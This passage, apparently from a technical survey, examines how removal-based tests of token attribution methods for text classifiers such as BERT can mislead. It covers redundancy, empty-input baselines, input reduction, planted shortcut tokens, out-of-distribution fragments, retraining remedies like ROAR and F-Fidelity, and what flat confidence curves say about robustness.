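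Redundancy may also make rankings unstable. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of their last layers. For texts on which both classifiers made the same prediction, they compared the quarter of tokens ranked most important for each. With BERT on SST-2, only 63% of the tokens on either list were on both when ranked by SHAP, and 53% when ranked by integrated gradients. They suggest, but did not test, that this happens because several words support the same class.

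In "the film is not bad", the effects of "not" and "bad" depend on each other. Removing "not" lowers confidence by 0.85 and removing "bad" lowers it by 0.60, but removing both lowers it by only 0.35. The curve therefore falls and then rises. The Shapley value is 0.30 for "not" but only 0.05 for "bad", because "bad" lowers confidence when "not" is absent and raises it by a similar amount when "not" is present.

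Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method also gives a score for the interaction itself. Take the rise in confidence from adding both words, and subtract the rises from adding each one alone:

- "touching" and "moving": 0.65 − 0.65 − 0.65 = −0.65
- "not" and "bad": 0.35 − (−0.25) − (−0.50) = 1.10

A negative score means the words overlap, as in the OR model, and a positive score means they work together, as in the AND model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists several methods that score pairs or groups of tokens for this reason. It also warns that explanations with different numbers of tokens are hard to compare, because the number of tokens removed affects the result.

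Carton and colleagues looked for both patterns in six datasets. They randomly removed increasing numbers of the words that annotators had marked as evidence, and measured how sufficiency and comprehensiveness declined. Removing a few words has little effect if the words are redundant, but greatly weakens the evidence if they depend on each other. The words were more redundant in the three datasets for classifying a single text, which included film reviews and personal attacks, and more dependent on each other in the three for comparing a text with a claim or question. Leave-one-out scores are therefore most likely to understate a word's role in tasks like sentiment classification, where researchers use these scores most.

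### A class predicted without any text

Some classifiers make a confident prediction when given no text. The classifier of personal attacks that Carton and colleagues studied predicts "no attack" for an empty input. In the comment "makes sense. have a good one.", the annotators marked nothing because there was no attack. Keeping only the marked words therefore meant giving the classifier an empty text, and its confidence dropped by just 0.029, so the empty explanation counted as almost perfectly sufficient by the usual measure.

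Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring everything against the confidence on an empty input, f(∅). In the notation used for the summary measures, leaving out the limits that keep the results between 0 and 1, their formulas become:

normalised comprehensiveness = [f(x) − f(x∖S)] / [f(x) − f(∅)]

normalised sufficiency = [f(S) − f(∅)] / [f(x) − f(∅)]

A higher score is now better on both measures. With this correction, the words marked in harmless comments were barely more informative than no words. The correction also removed a large difference between the two classes in FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. Similar differences remained in film reviews and reading comprehension, so default predictions don't explain those.

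Removing tokens can't show whether a classifier relies on a token's absence, even with normalisation. For example, a classifier may label a comment harmless because it contains no insult. To test for this, a researcher has to add an insult and check whether the prediction changes.

### A positive word in positive company

A study of Amazon Kindle reviews suggests how quickly redundancy builds up. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much the presence of a sentiment word changes the probability that a review is positive. To study a positive word, the researchers grouped the reviews by how many more positive than negative words they contained, not counting the word itself. They did the reverse for negative words.

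| Surplus of words with the same sentiment | Effect of a positive word | Effect of a negative word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.547 | −0.493 |
| 1 | 0.459 | −0.498 |
| 2 | 0.289 | −0.325 |
| 3 | 0.239 | −0.207 |

The average effect of a positive word falls by more than half, from 0.547 to 0.239. This is the effect on the review's own label, not on a classifier's confidence, so it is not a result about classifiers. According to an earlier workshop paper, *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), the label comes from the customer's star rating, with four or five stars counted as positive and one or two as negative.

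The rows show the surplus of positive words over negative ones, so a review with three of each belongs in the first row. Some of the decline is unavoidable, because if 75% of reviews would be positive without the word, adding it can't raise the figure by more than 25 points. A classifier trained on such reviews would probably show the same pattern, but the table doesn't test this.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that average effects are a poor way to identify words that really carry sentiment, and propose probabilities of necessity and sufficiency instead. Write p₁ for the probability of a positive review with the word and p₀ for the probability without it. For a positive word, their formulas simplify to

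necessity = 1 − p₀/p₁  and  sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀)

Invented probabilities that roughly match the first and last rows show what this changes:

| Surplus | p₀ | p₁ | Effect | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.96 |

When a positive word appears among other positive words, its necessity shrinks along with its average effect, and only its sufficiency stays high. Necessity is therefore no better than the average effect at identifying such a word. The formulas also assume that a given word never raises the classifier's score for some reviews and lowers it for others, but "not", "never" and "hardly" can violate this assumption, according to the workshop paper itself.

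In the workshop paper's tests, ranking words directly by the two probabilities identified spurious words slightly more accurately than ranking them by average effects in film reviews (39% correct against 35%) and Kindle reviews (45% against 44%), but less accurately in both datasets of toxic comments.

### Comparing the fall with random tokens

Even a large fall in confidence is weak evidence for a ranking without a random baseline. Basu and Chakraborty make this comparison the core of *ICE*, for tokens that are kept instead of removed. They measure how much of the prediction survives with

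retention = [s(kept tokens) − s(∅)] / [s(x) − s(∅)]

where s is the model's score for its prediction. This is the same formula as Carton and colleagues' normalised sufficiency. For an instruction-following model, the "empty input" is the usual prompt with no text in it.

In one example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive with a score of 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, and with no text it is 0.50. The retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. The test then computes the retention of 50 random pairs of tokens. If the chosen pair has higher retention than 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

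The p-value is the probability of doing at least this well by chance:

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (50 + 1)

In the example the p-value is 5/51, or about 0.10, so the evidence is weaker than it looks from the 92% win rate. Even a pair that beat all 50 random sets would have a p-value of about 0.02.

Testing hundreds of texts requires a correction for chance successes, which can make the results look worse than they are. For BERT, Basu and Chakraborty used 100 random sets per text and up to 500 texts per dataset, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101. Under their correction, no text in a set of 500 counts as significant unless at least 50 texts reach that minimum. They report that 0% of texts were significant for three of the four attribution methods on SST-2, but each of those methods could still have beaten every random set on dozens of texts.

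The main experiment tested gradient rankings as well as attention, which made 56 combinations of model, dataset and method. Deleting the top-ranked fifth of the tokens did worse than deleting random sets in 18 of them, of which 14 used gradients and four used attention. Some were only slightly worse, since 6 of the 18 win rates were within three points of 50%, and only two were below 40%.

The gradient rankings often ranked function words from the start of the sentence highest. In one text containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient for Llama 3.1 picked out "a" and beat none of the random sets. But on e-SNLI, gradients for the same model had a win rate of 97.2%, the highest in the experiment, so the method alone doesn't explain the failure.

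*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing six attribution methods on two BERT-based classifiers, partly using artificial sequences of periods and commas. These sequences contain no meaningful words, so any preference for a token or position is easy to detect. The preferences depended on the attribution method, the model and the random seed.

Basu and Chakraborty also compared raw scores with the random baseline, using the reasoning that models write before they answer. They removed whole sentences instead of tokens and ran 120 tests across ten models, six tasks and two measures. They counted a raw *ERASER*-style score as positive above 0.5, and a win rate against the baseline as positive above 55%. The two results disagreed in 53 tests (44%), and in 49 of these only the raw score was positive.

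For example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.86 on film-review sentiment but a win rate of 20%. Both thresholds are arbitrary, but these two figures would conflict under any reasonable choice. The high raw score means that the answer changed when sentences were removed, but given the low win rate, removing other sentences usually had at least as large an effect.

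Doing better than random removal is also limited evidence, because an attribution method can do so even when the classifier's predictions are meaningless. Zafar and colleagues made their classifiers' predictions meaningless by replacing the trained last layers with random weights. Removing the tokens chosen by each attribution method still changed the prediction sooner than removing random tokens. With SHAP, the share of tokens removed before the prediction changed was almost half the share for random removal.

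Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure of the methods, but it isn't a failure to measure token reliance, because a classifier with random weights also depends more on some tokens than on others. It does mean that a ranking can beat the random baseline even if the classifier has learned nothing about the task.

### Planting a word that the classifier has to use

Normally nobody knows which tokens a classifier really relies on, so there is no answer key for a ranking. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, made one by planting artificial tokens in the training data. They copied real texts, inserted the tokens at random positions, and set the label according to a rule:

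- Single token: one token means class 0 and another means class 1.
- Token in context: the same tokens determine the class only if a third token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the class depends on which comes first.

The altered copies made each dataset 20% larger. Two checks confirmed that the classifiers had learned the rules. On new texts with planted tokens, classifiers trained on the enlarged datasets were at least 99.7% accurate, while those trained only on the original data scored 50%, which is chance.

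The table shows how many of the planted tokens each method ranked at the top on SST-2. The recurrent network was an LSTM.

| Ranking | BERT: single / context / ordered | Recurrent network: single / context / ordered |
|---|---|---|
| gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 |
| gradient, mean of the vector | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.28 / 0.23 / 0.28 |
| gradient times embedding | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 |
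| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 |

The best method for one architecture can be nearly useless for another, and small choices within a method matter a lot. For BERT, using the length of the gradient vector worked almost perfectly, while using its mean worked poorly. Integrated gradients found the single token in 29% to 81% of texts, depending mainly on the baseline. The tests did not include plain leave-one-out.

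The length of the gradient vector did badly in Zhou and Shah's removal test on ordinary film reviews. The two results are compatible because that test used a different model and measures how well a method orders all the words, whereas the planted-token test measures whether it finds one or two decisive tokens. Success with planted tokens therefore doesn't guarantee a good removal order. Real cues are also weaker than a planted token that always determines the label, and they overlap with other evidence.

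Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more realistic cue. They put one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. Although only about 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, replacing the original name in positive reviews with the one from the negative reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. The opposite swap lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%.

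Accuracy dropped by 4 points even when each name appeared in only 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label in only 80% of those.

Eshuijs and colleagues then tested whether attribution scores could distinguish the planted names from random ones. LIME did about as well as their own method, which traces the output of certain attention heads back to the tokens, and both beat integrated gradients. Their method left a wider gap between the scores of planted and random names, which makes it easier to use when the right threshold is unknown. It also needs only one run of the model per text, while LIME needs 3,000.

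*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) reports a related test on features inside GPT-2 instead of tokens. The test used pairs of sentences that differed by a known change in sentiment. Attribution scores achieved 0.792 at locating inserted sentiment but 0.520 at locating deleted sentiment, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This fits the problem with harmless comments, where the evidence for a class is something missing from the text.

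### Reading steep and flat curves

For a single text, a steep fall shows that the prediction depends on something in the set of tokens removed so far, but not that the last token removed was the important one. If "touching" is removed first from the invented review, the curve stays flat, then drops by 0.65 when "moving" is removed. If the order is reversed, the same drop comes when "touching" is removed.

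A flat curve for a single text shows that the classifier can make the same prediction without the removed tokens, but it may still have used them. If confidence on an empty input is just as high, the classifier predicts that class by default, and the curve could hardly have fallen. If it is much lower, the next step is to run the classifier on only the removed tokens. If they restore the confidence by themselves, the text probably contained the same evidence twice.

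A steep curve for a whole dataset shows that predictions tend to depend on a few top-ranked tokens in each text. Because those tokens differ from text to text, the curve doesn't show how much the classifier relies on any particular word. Measuring that requires removing the word from every text that contains it and comparing the result with that of removing random words from the same texts.

A flat curve for a dataset is especially weak evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on rare words. If a word occurs in 2% of texts and removing it lowers confidence by 0.6 in each, it adds only 0.012 to the average fall. The actors' names in Eshuijs and colleagues' experiment were even rarer in the training data, so removing them would barely have changed a curve averaged over ordinary reviews.

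## Predictions on inputs unlike the training data

Removing words from a review soon leaves text that nobody would write, such as "a but acting". A removal test still relies on the classifier's confidence on that fragment. In 2018, Feng and colleagues showed that models can be very confident on fragments that mean nothing to people, so it is unclear how informative high or low confidence on such inputs is.

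### Input reduction

Input reduction removes the least important word, scores the remaining words again, and repeats until removing the next word would change the prediction. The words left should be the ones that matter most.

Feng and colleagues tested word removal on three models, none of them a transformer. One answered questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which every answer is a stretch of a given passage. Another labelled SNLI sentence pairs, and the third answered questions about images from the VQA dataset. The researchers removed words only from the questions and the second SNLI sentences, leaving the passages, first sentences and images intact.

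One SQuAD passage describes where two American football teams practised before the Super Bowl. The Broncos used Stanford University. The table shows the question after each removal, with the model's confidence in the first and last word of its answer.

| Question | First word | Last word |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
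| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The procedure removes "Broncos" first because that word has the lowest score. Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the model still answers "Stanford University" and its confidence hardly changes. Confidence drops only when "Where" is removed, and even then the answer stays the same. The low score for "Broncos" was accurate, since the model didn't depend on the word. As Feng and colleagues point out, the fault lies with the model, not with the scoring method.

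Feng and colleagues used a beam search to look for the shortest possible fragments, which reduced the average SQuAD question to 2.27 words, the average SNLI sentence to 1.50 and the average VQA question to 2.30. To test whether these fragments made sense to people, they took 200 examples per task that the model had got right and gave crowd workers either the full or the reduced version. On SQuAD, the workers' F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping answers, fell from 80.58 to 31.72. On VQA, their accuracy fell from 76.11% to 40.60%. On SNLI, it fell from 76.40% to 27.66% when the second sentence followed from the first, but only from 55.40% to 52.66% for neutral examples, which people found hard even in full.

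Other workers chose between each reduced input and a version of the same input with an equal number of words removed at random. For SQuAD, they preferred the reduced question 53.70% of the time, so it looked little better to them than the randomly shortened one.

Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for putting nearly all the probability on one answer, and the training data never include inputs on which the model should be unsure. They checked whether training for too long was the cause, but versions of the SQuAD model saved earlier in training behaved the same way.

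If that diagnosis is right, training a model to be unsure about fragments should help. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes, and is highest when all classes are equally probable. Feng and colleagues continued training each model to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

where the first sum runs over ordinary examples x with their correct labels y, the second over reduced examples x̃, H is the entropy, and λ sets the weight of the second sum.

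| Task | Words left, before and after | Accuracy on full inputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 → 4.97 | 77.41 → 78.03 |
| SNLI | 1.50 → 2.20 | 85.71 → 85.72 |
| VQA | 2.30 → 2.87 | 61.61 → 61.54 |

The fragments became longer, with almost no loss of accuracy. Before this training, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Afterwards, the reduction stopped at "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. People also did better on the new SQuAD fragments, scoring 51.61 instead of 31.72. Training on randomly shortened inputs of the same length did not produce these improvements.

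### The same test on transformers

Transformers behaved similarly. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, applied input reduction to the transformers BERT and XLNet. SQuAD questions shrank from an average of 11.54 tokens to 2.32 for BERT and 2.65 for XLNet. Feng and colleagues' older recurrent model had reduced them to 2.04, so pretraining on large amounts of text made little difference. People gave exactly the right answer to 32% of BERT's fragments, compared with 82.3% of the full questions and 17% of randomly shortened ones.

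The most common fragment for SQuAD, at 40%, was an empty question. In those cases the model picked the same answer from the passage alone as it had with the full question, much as a classifier of personal attacks predicts "no attack" for an empty comment.

BERT was more confident about the reduced question than the full one in 85% of cases. This figure overstates the problem, because the procedure removes the word whose absence leaves confidence highest at every step, so it is in effect a search for fragments that the model is confident about.

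Longpre and colleagues nevertheless doubt that overconfidence is the explanation. Earlier research had found that the confidence of pretrained transformers matches their accuracy better on unfamiliar texts, so they should have produced longer fragments, but they didn't. The fragments also weren't arbitrary. Those from two BERT models trained from different random starting points overlapped by 57.1%, compared with 13.8% for random fragments. Fragments found with a model trained on one dataset also worked for models trained on others, closing 46.6% of the gap between random fragments and full questions. Penalising confidence on fragments lowered performance on twelve other datasets by an average of 2.7 points.

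The overlap and the transfer are good evidence that the fragments carry real information. For example, one question about the last surviving news cinema in the United Kingdom was reduced to "news". That word appears right beside the answer in the passage, so it works well as a search term, even though a person wouldn't read it as a question. The argument about pretrained models is weaker, because good calibration on an unfamiliar kind of article is little evidence of good calibration on two-word fragments. Even when a fragment contains a useful cue, it can deserve less confidence than the full question.

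The evidence on sentiment is more mixed. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applied input reduction to a BERT classifier of sentiment towards a particular target. It found that most of the reduced texts it discusses could be interpreted sensibly, but these were a few selected examples. Given only the word "words" from Crothers and colleagues' review excerpt, a classifier was 94.6% confident. Outside classification, *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers* (Newcomb and Kalita, 2022) found that an average of 62.3% of the words in an arithmetic problem could be removed before a recurrent network's answer became wrong.

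The question-answering results for BERT and XLNet show that pretraining alone doesn't remove the problem. Both models are old, though, and a current decoder-only model with a classification prompt may behave differently.

### Lost information or a strange input

Input reduction shows confidence staying high when it arguably should fall. The more common worry about removal tests is the opposite, that confidence falls when the removed word didn't matter. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, is the source of the best-known version of this argument. Applied to text, it goes as follows:

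1. Training determines how a classifier responds to texts like those in the training data, but not how it responds to very different ones.
2. Removing tokens produces texts unlike those in the training data.
3. On such texts, confidence can change for reasons unrelated to the information in the removed tokens.
4. A removal test measures only the total change in confidence.
5. A fall in confidence therefore doesn't show, by itself, that the classifier was using information from the removed tokens.

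The fourth premise is true by definition. As an example of the third, replacing a comma with a padding token lowered the classifier's confidence on a film review by 0.089. The second premise is a matter of degree, since a long review with one adjective missing is not very unusual.

It helps to write the argument as an equation. Suppose g is a classifier like f, except that its training also included texts with missing tokens. Then

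f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ) = [f(x) − g(x₋ᵢ)] + [g(x₋ᵢ) − f(x₋ᵢ)]

The first bracket is roughly the effect of losing the information and the second the effect of the strange input. Deleting "superb" from "a dull plot but superb acting" lowered confidence from 0.90 to 0.22. If g gave the shortened sentence 0.45, then 0.45 of the fall would be due to lost information and 0.23 to strangeness. (All of these numbers are invented.)

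Hase and colleagues reject this way of dividing the fall, at least as an account of a single trained model. Only the input changed between the two runs, so the removal caused the whole fall. Asking what would have happened if such inputs had been familiar means asking about g, a different model trained on different data.

That reply is correct, and it is enough for someone who only wants to know what a classifier does when a word is missing. But it establishes only that the whole removal, including whatever replaced the token, caused the fall. In the comma example, the padding token was part of the cause, so the fall does not show that the classifier relied on the comma.

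Hase and colleagues add a stronger objection, that an importance score partly reflects things other than what the classifier learned from its data if it depends on an input of a kind that never occurred in training. These include the random initial weights, the order of the training examples, and technical settings. Because people expect the score to reflect what the classifier learned, Hase and colleagues call such scores "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

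One example is a BERT model trained on a sentiment dictionary to classify single words as positive or negative. To score a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with the mask token. The input is then a lone mask, whichever word was there before, so every score depends on the model's prediction for the mask. The dictionary contains no masks, so nothing in the training data determines that prediction.

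In an invented example, two such models differ only in their random starting weights. Both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive and "dull" a 0.95 probability of being negative.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| probability of "positive" for a lone mask | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| leave-one-out score of "superb" | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| leave-one-out score of "dull" | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The two models classify both words identically, but positive words seem unimportant in model A and very important in model B. Neither set of scores is evidence of what the models learned from the dictionary.

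This is an extreme case, because a lone mask has no context. A 20-word sentence with one mask still contains 19 ordinary words of the kind that are common in the classifier's training data. In practice, the objection matters more the further removal takes a text from that data.

### How far removal moves a text

Crothers and colleagues measured how far masking tokens moves the vectors that represent texts inside BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. They averaged the token vectors from the second-last layer to get one vector per text, then replaced the top-ranked tokens with the unknown token, one at a time. For a dataset of tweets about climate change, masking a number of tokens equal to half the average text length moved the centre of the dataset by a cosine distance of 0.46 for BERT and 0.34 for RoBERTa, where 0 means the vectors point the same way. The vectors' entries also became less varied,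 presumably because so much of each text was now the same token.

Masking tokens moved short texts away from the training data faster than long ones. In a two-dimensional map of the vectors, masking two tokens placed the SST-2 sentences, which averaged 12.25 tokens in this experiment, far from the training data. The same number of masks barely moved the Wikipedia comments, which averaged 97.22 tokens.

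According to Crothers and colleagues, long texts have the same problem, because it takes more masking to change their class. They report that this took an average of 69.6% of the tokens for BERT on the Wikipedia comments and 88.2% for RoBERTa. But these averages count comments whose class never changed as 100%. Without those comments, which made up 9% of the total for BERT and 86% for RoBERTa, the averages are about 67% and 16%, so the claim holds for BERT but not for RoBERTa.

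The movement of the vectors is also hard to interpret. Masking the most important words of a review should move its vector, because the review has lost much of its meaning. Crothers and colleagues didn't compare this with masking random words, which would have helped to separate the effect of losing meaning from the effect of masking itself. A two-dimensional map can make groups look further apart than they are. The measurements show that partly masked texts are unusual, but we can only infer from this that the predictions are unreliable.

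Small removals look less worrying when measured by accuracy. Pham and colleagues compared how many points of accuracy BERT classifiers lost under three kinds of change.

| Change to the text | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| one token deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| one token replaced using BERT | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| about half the tokens deleted | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

Pham and colleagues report that deleting one token lowers accuracy by about 1 to 4 points, although the drop for e-SNLI is nearly 5. They conclude that a sentence with one missing word doesn't need repair. The e-SNLI results fit this conclusion well, since replacing the token with a more natural one lowered accuracy almost as much as deleting it. The comparison is imperfect because a replacement can introduce a new meaning as well as restore the grammar, and because confidence can change without affecting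 accuracy.

These results suggest that leave-one-out scores and the first few steps of a curve are fairly safe for a fine-tuned encoder, at least when the text isn't very short. The later part of the curve is much harder to interpret because the text has by then both lost a lot of information and become very strange, and the curve can't separate the effects of the two. For general-purpose decoders, even the early steps may be doubtful, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh flagged many altered texts as out-of-distribution for an instruction-following version of Gemma-2b.

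### What the remedies change

Researchers have proposed several ways around the problem. Most of them change the classifier, which also changes what the result is about.

| Remedy | Classifier under test | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| retraining after removal | a new one for each ranking and amount removed | whether the remaining words are enough to learn the task |
| training on randomly reduced texts | a new one, which can replace the original | the new classifier's reliance on tokens |
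| fine-tuning for evaluation only | an adapted copy | the copy's response to removal |
| comparison with random tokens | the original | whether the top-ranked tokens matter more than others |
| rewriting by another model | the original | whether changing the top-ranked tokens can change the class |

#### Retraining after removal

The first remedy is the retraining test that Pham and colleagues used to compare leave-one-out with input marginalisation. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* introduced the test as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The new classifier is trained on texts with missing tokens, so such texts are no longer unlike its training data.

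In Pham and colleagues' experiment on SST-2, accuracy was 92.62% with the full text. A classifier retrained with 10% of the words deleted reached 89.22% when the words were chosen at random and 74.59% when leave-one-out chose them. Retraining rules out unfamiliar inputs as the explanation for this gap, so leave-one-out does find words that carry sentiment.

Removing tokens and retraining (ROAR) doesn't show how much the original classifier relied on those tokens. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR tests a series of retrained models, so its results reflect the key features of the dataset more than those of any one model. Suppose a classifier ignores "superb" and uses only "acting". A ranking that correctly puts "acting" first would do badly under ROAR, because a classifier retrained without "acting" can learn to use "superb" instead.

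This also explains why ROAR is inconclusive when accuracy stays high. Either the ranking was poor, or the remaining text contained the same evidence as the removed tokens. Madsen and colleagues illustrate this with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." After "great" is removed, "liked" still indicates the sentiment, and a retrained classifier can use it even if the original classifier never did.

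Recursive ROAR, described earlier, addresses this problem. Once the retrained classifier depends on "liked", a good attribution method should rank the word highly, and the next round removes it. On an artificial task with four interchangeable informative features out of 16, recursive ROAR reproduced the ideal removal order, but plain ROAR did not. On Diabetes, a dataset of texts averaging about 2,200 tokens, only the recursive version showed that gradients did better than random. However, from the second round onwards, the rankings no longer describe the original classifier.

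Retraining is also slow, since testing nine removal levels with five repeats each requires training 45 classifiers per attribution method. The retrained classifier may also learn from where tokens were masked. If a ranking tends to mask adjectives in positive reviews and verbs in negative ones, the positions of the masks reveal the class. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, call this information leakage. It keeps the retrained classifier's accuracy high, so a good ranking can look like a poor one. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR scores, but blurriness is a property of image heatmaps and has no obvious counterpart in a ranking of words.

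#### Training on reduced texts

Hase and colleagues prefer to train a single classifier to handle missing tokens from the start. Their method, counterfactual training, adds to each training batch a copy of every text that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Choosing the tokens at random avoids favouring any attribution method. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points.

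The new training also changed the results of removal tests. The table shows the largest fall in confidence, in percentage points, that parallel local search found.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.95 | 86.18 |
| BoolQ | 72.78 | 47.80 |
| Evidence Inference | 56.31 | 38.71 |
| FEVER | 37.72 | 24.07 |
| MultiRC | 39.95 | 26.96 |

On the four datasets with longer texts, the fall shrank by about a third. Hase and colleagues argue that this is because unfamiliar inputs can more easily push a classifier's confidence to an extreme. That is probably part of the reason. But a classifier trained on texts with half or more of the tokens missing has also had to learn to use whatever evidence is left, so it may actually depend less on any particular word. We can't tell from the table how much each explanation contributes.

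Feng and colleagues also trained their models on fragments, but they used entropy training, which pushes the model towards equal probabilities for all classes. Counterfactual training keeps the original label, so the model learns how often each class goes with the words that remain. In a dataset where 90% of comments are harmless, a classifier that learned this perfectly would give a nearly empty comment a probability of about 0.9 of being harmless. Perfect entropy training would make it 0.5. If removing words left a harmless comment nearly empty, confidence that started at 0.95 would therefore fall by about 0.05 after counterfactual training and 0.45 after entropy training. The size of the fall depends on how the classifier was trained to treat missing words, and no way of training it to do so is neutral.

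#### Fine-tuning for evaluation only

Zheng and colleagues keep the original classifier in use and run the test on a copy, which they fine-tune on texts with random tokens masked, up to a set share β of each text. They use the same copy to test every attribution method. Because the masks are random, their positions give no information about the class.

The test then removes a random selection of the top-ranked tokens, never more than the copy has learned to handle. If a text has n tokens, s of them top-ranked, and the researcher wants to remove a share α of those, the share actually removed is

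α⁺ = min(α, βn/s)

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, 40 of them top-ranked, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. Without the limit, the test would remove 20 tokens. The limit is 10 tokens, so α⁺ is 0.25.

To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues took a reasonable attribution method and added increasing amounts of random noise to its scores. A good test should rank the resulting versions from least to most noisy. On one set of images, the correlation with the correct order was 0.60 for F-Fidelity and −0.81 for plain removal, with signs arranged so that 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 is the exact reverse.

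On SST-2, however, plain removal had a perfect average correlation of 1.00 with a recurrent network as the classifier, against 0.99 for F-Fidelity. Distinguishing a sensible ranking from one full of noise is easy, so this result doesn't prove that plain removal could separate two good methods. But it gives no reason to expect the problem to be as serious for text as for images.

#### Keeping the original classifier

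Basu and Chakraborty object that F-Fidelity tests how faithful an explanation would be if the model could handle altered inputs, whereas an auditor needs to know about the deployed model. This objection seems decisive for an auditor, and it also applies to ROAR. It doesn't apply to counterfactual training if the developer deploys the classifier trained that way, because the tested model is then the deployed one. Someone testing another company's classifier can't retrain and redeploy it.

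Some researchers accept that every removal operator produces unfamiliar inputs, and rely on a comparison with removing random tokens. Random removal also produces strange texts, so the comparison controls for some of the strangeness, but not all of it. If the top-ranked tokens are mostly nouns and verbs, removing them may leave a stranger text than removing a random mixture that includes articles and commas.

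Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also keep the classifier as it is, but make the altered text more natural. They mask the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest and have a second language model, the editor, fill the gaps with words that fit a different class. If the prediction doesn't change, they mask 20%, and so on up to 50%. A better ranking should change the prediction with fewer tokens masked. With the instruction-following Gemma-2b on SST-2, they flagged between 1% and 11% of the edited texts as out-of-distribution, depending on the editor and the attribution method. When the tokens were deleted instead, they flagged 20% to 81%.

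The choice of editor also made little difference to how the attribution methods ranked, whereas the ordinary operators often gave different rankings from one another for the instruction-following model. But a good ranking helped only slightly. On SST-2, leave-one-out needed about 41% of the tokens to change the class and random choice about 45%, counting texts that never changed class as 50%. On AG News, no method consistently beat random choice.

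An editor that changes "superb" to "awful" removes evidence for one class and adds evidence for another. The prediction may then change even if deleting "superb" alone would not have changed it, so the method measures the influence of a position in the text rather than the classifier's reliance on the original word. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may learn to exploit the classifier's shortcuts. It could then change the predicted class by inserting a word unrelated to the sentiment, while the text still reads naturally.

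## Whether a flat curve shows that a classifier is robust

If a classifier keeps its prediction while a researcher removes half the text, it is tempting to call the classifier robust. That word needs a definition first. A classifier is robust to a stated set of changes if its prediction stays right under every change in the set, where the set contains only changes that leave the true label alone. Write h(x) for the class predicted for text x, y for the true label, and B(x) for the altered versions of x that still deserve the label y. Robustness at x then means

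h(x̄) = y for every x̄ in B(x)

A classifier can be robust to typing errors but not to paraphrase, so calling it "robust" means little until someone names the changes.

Some definitions of robustness are weaker. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) requires only that the prediction for the altered text x̄ be the same as for the original text x. Under this definition, a classifier that labels every online comment "acceptable" is robust, and its confidence-drop curves could also be flat.

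Getting from a flat curve to robustness in the stricter sense takes four assumptions, even if the original prediction was right:

- The removals left the true label alone.
- Removing other tokens, equal in number, would have had as little effect.
- The classifier copes with substitutions, insertions and rewording as well as it copes with deletions.
- What holds for the average text holds for each text.

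### Deletions that change the right answer

Deleting "superb" from "a dull plot but superb acting" leaves a review that most people would call negative. A classifier whose score for "positive" stayed at 0.90 would be wrong, even though its curve would be flatter than that of a classifier whose score dropped to 0.22.

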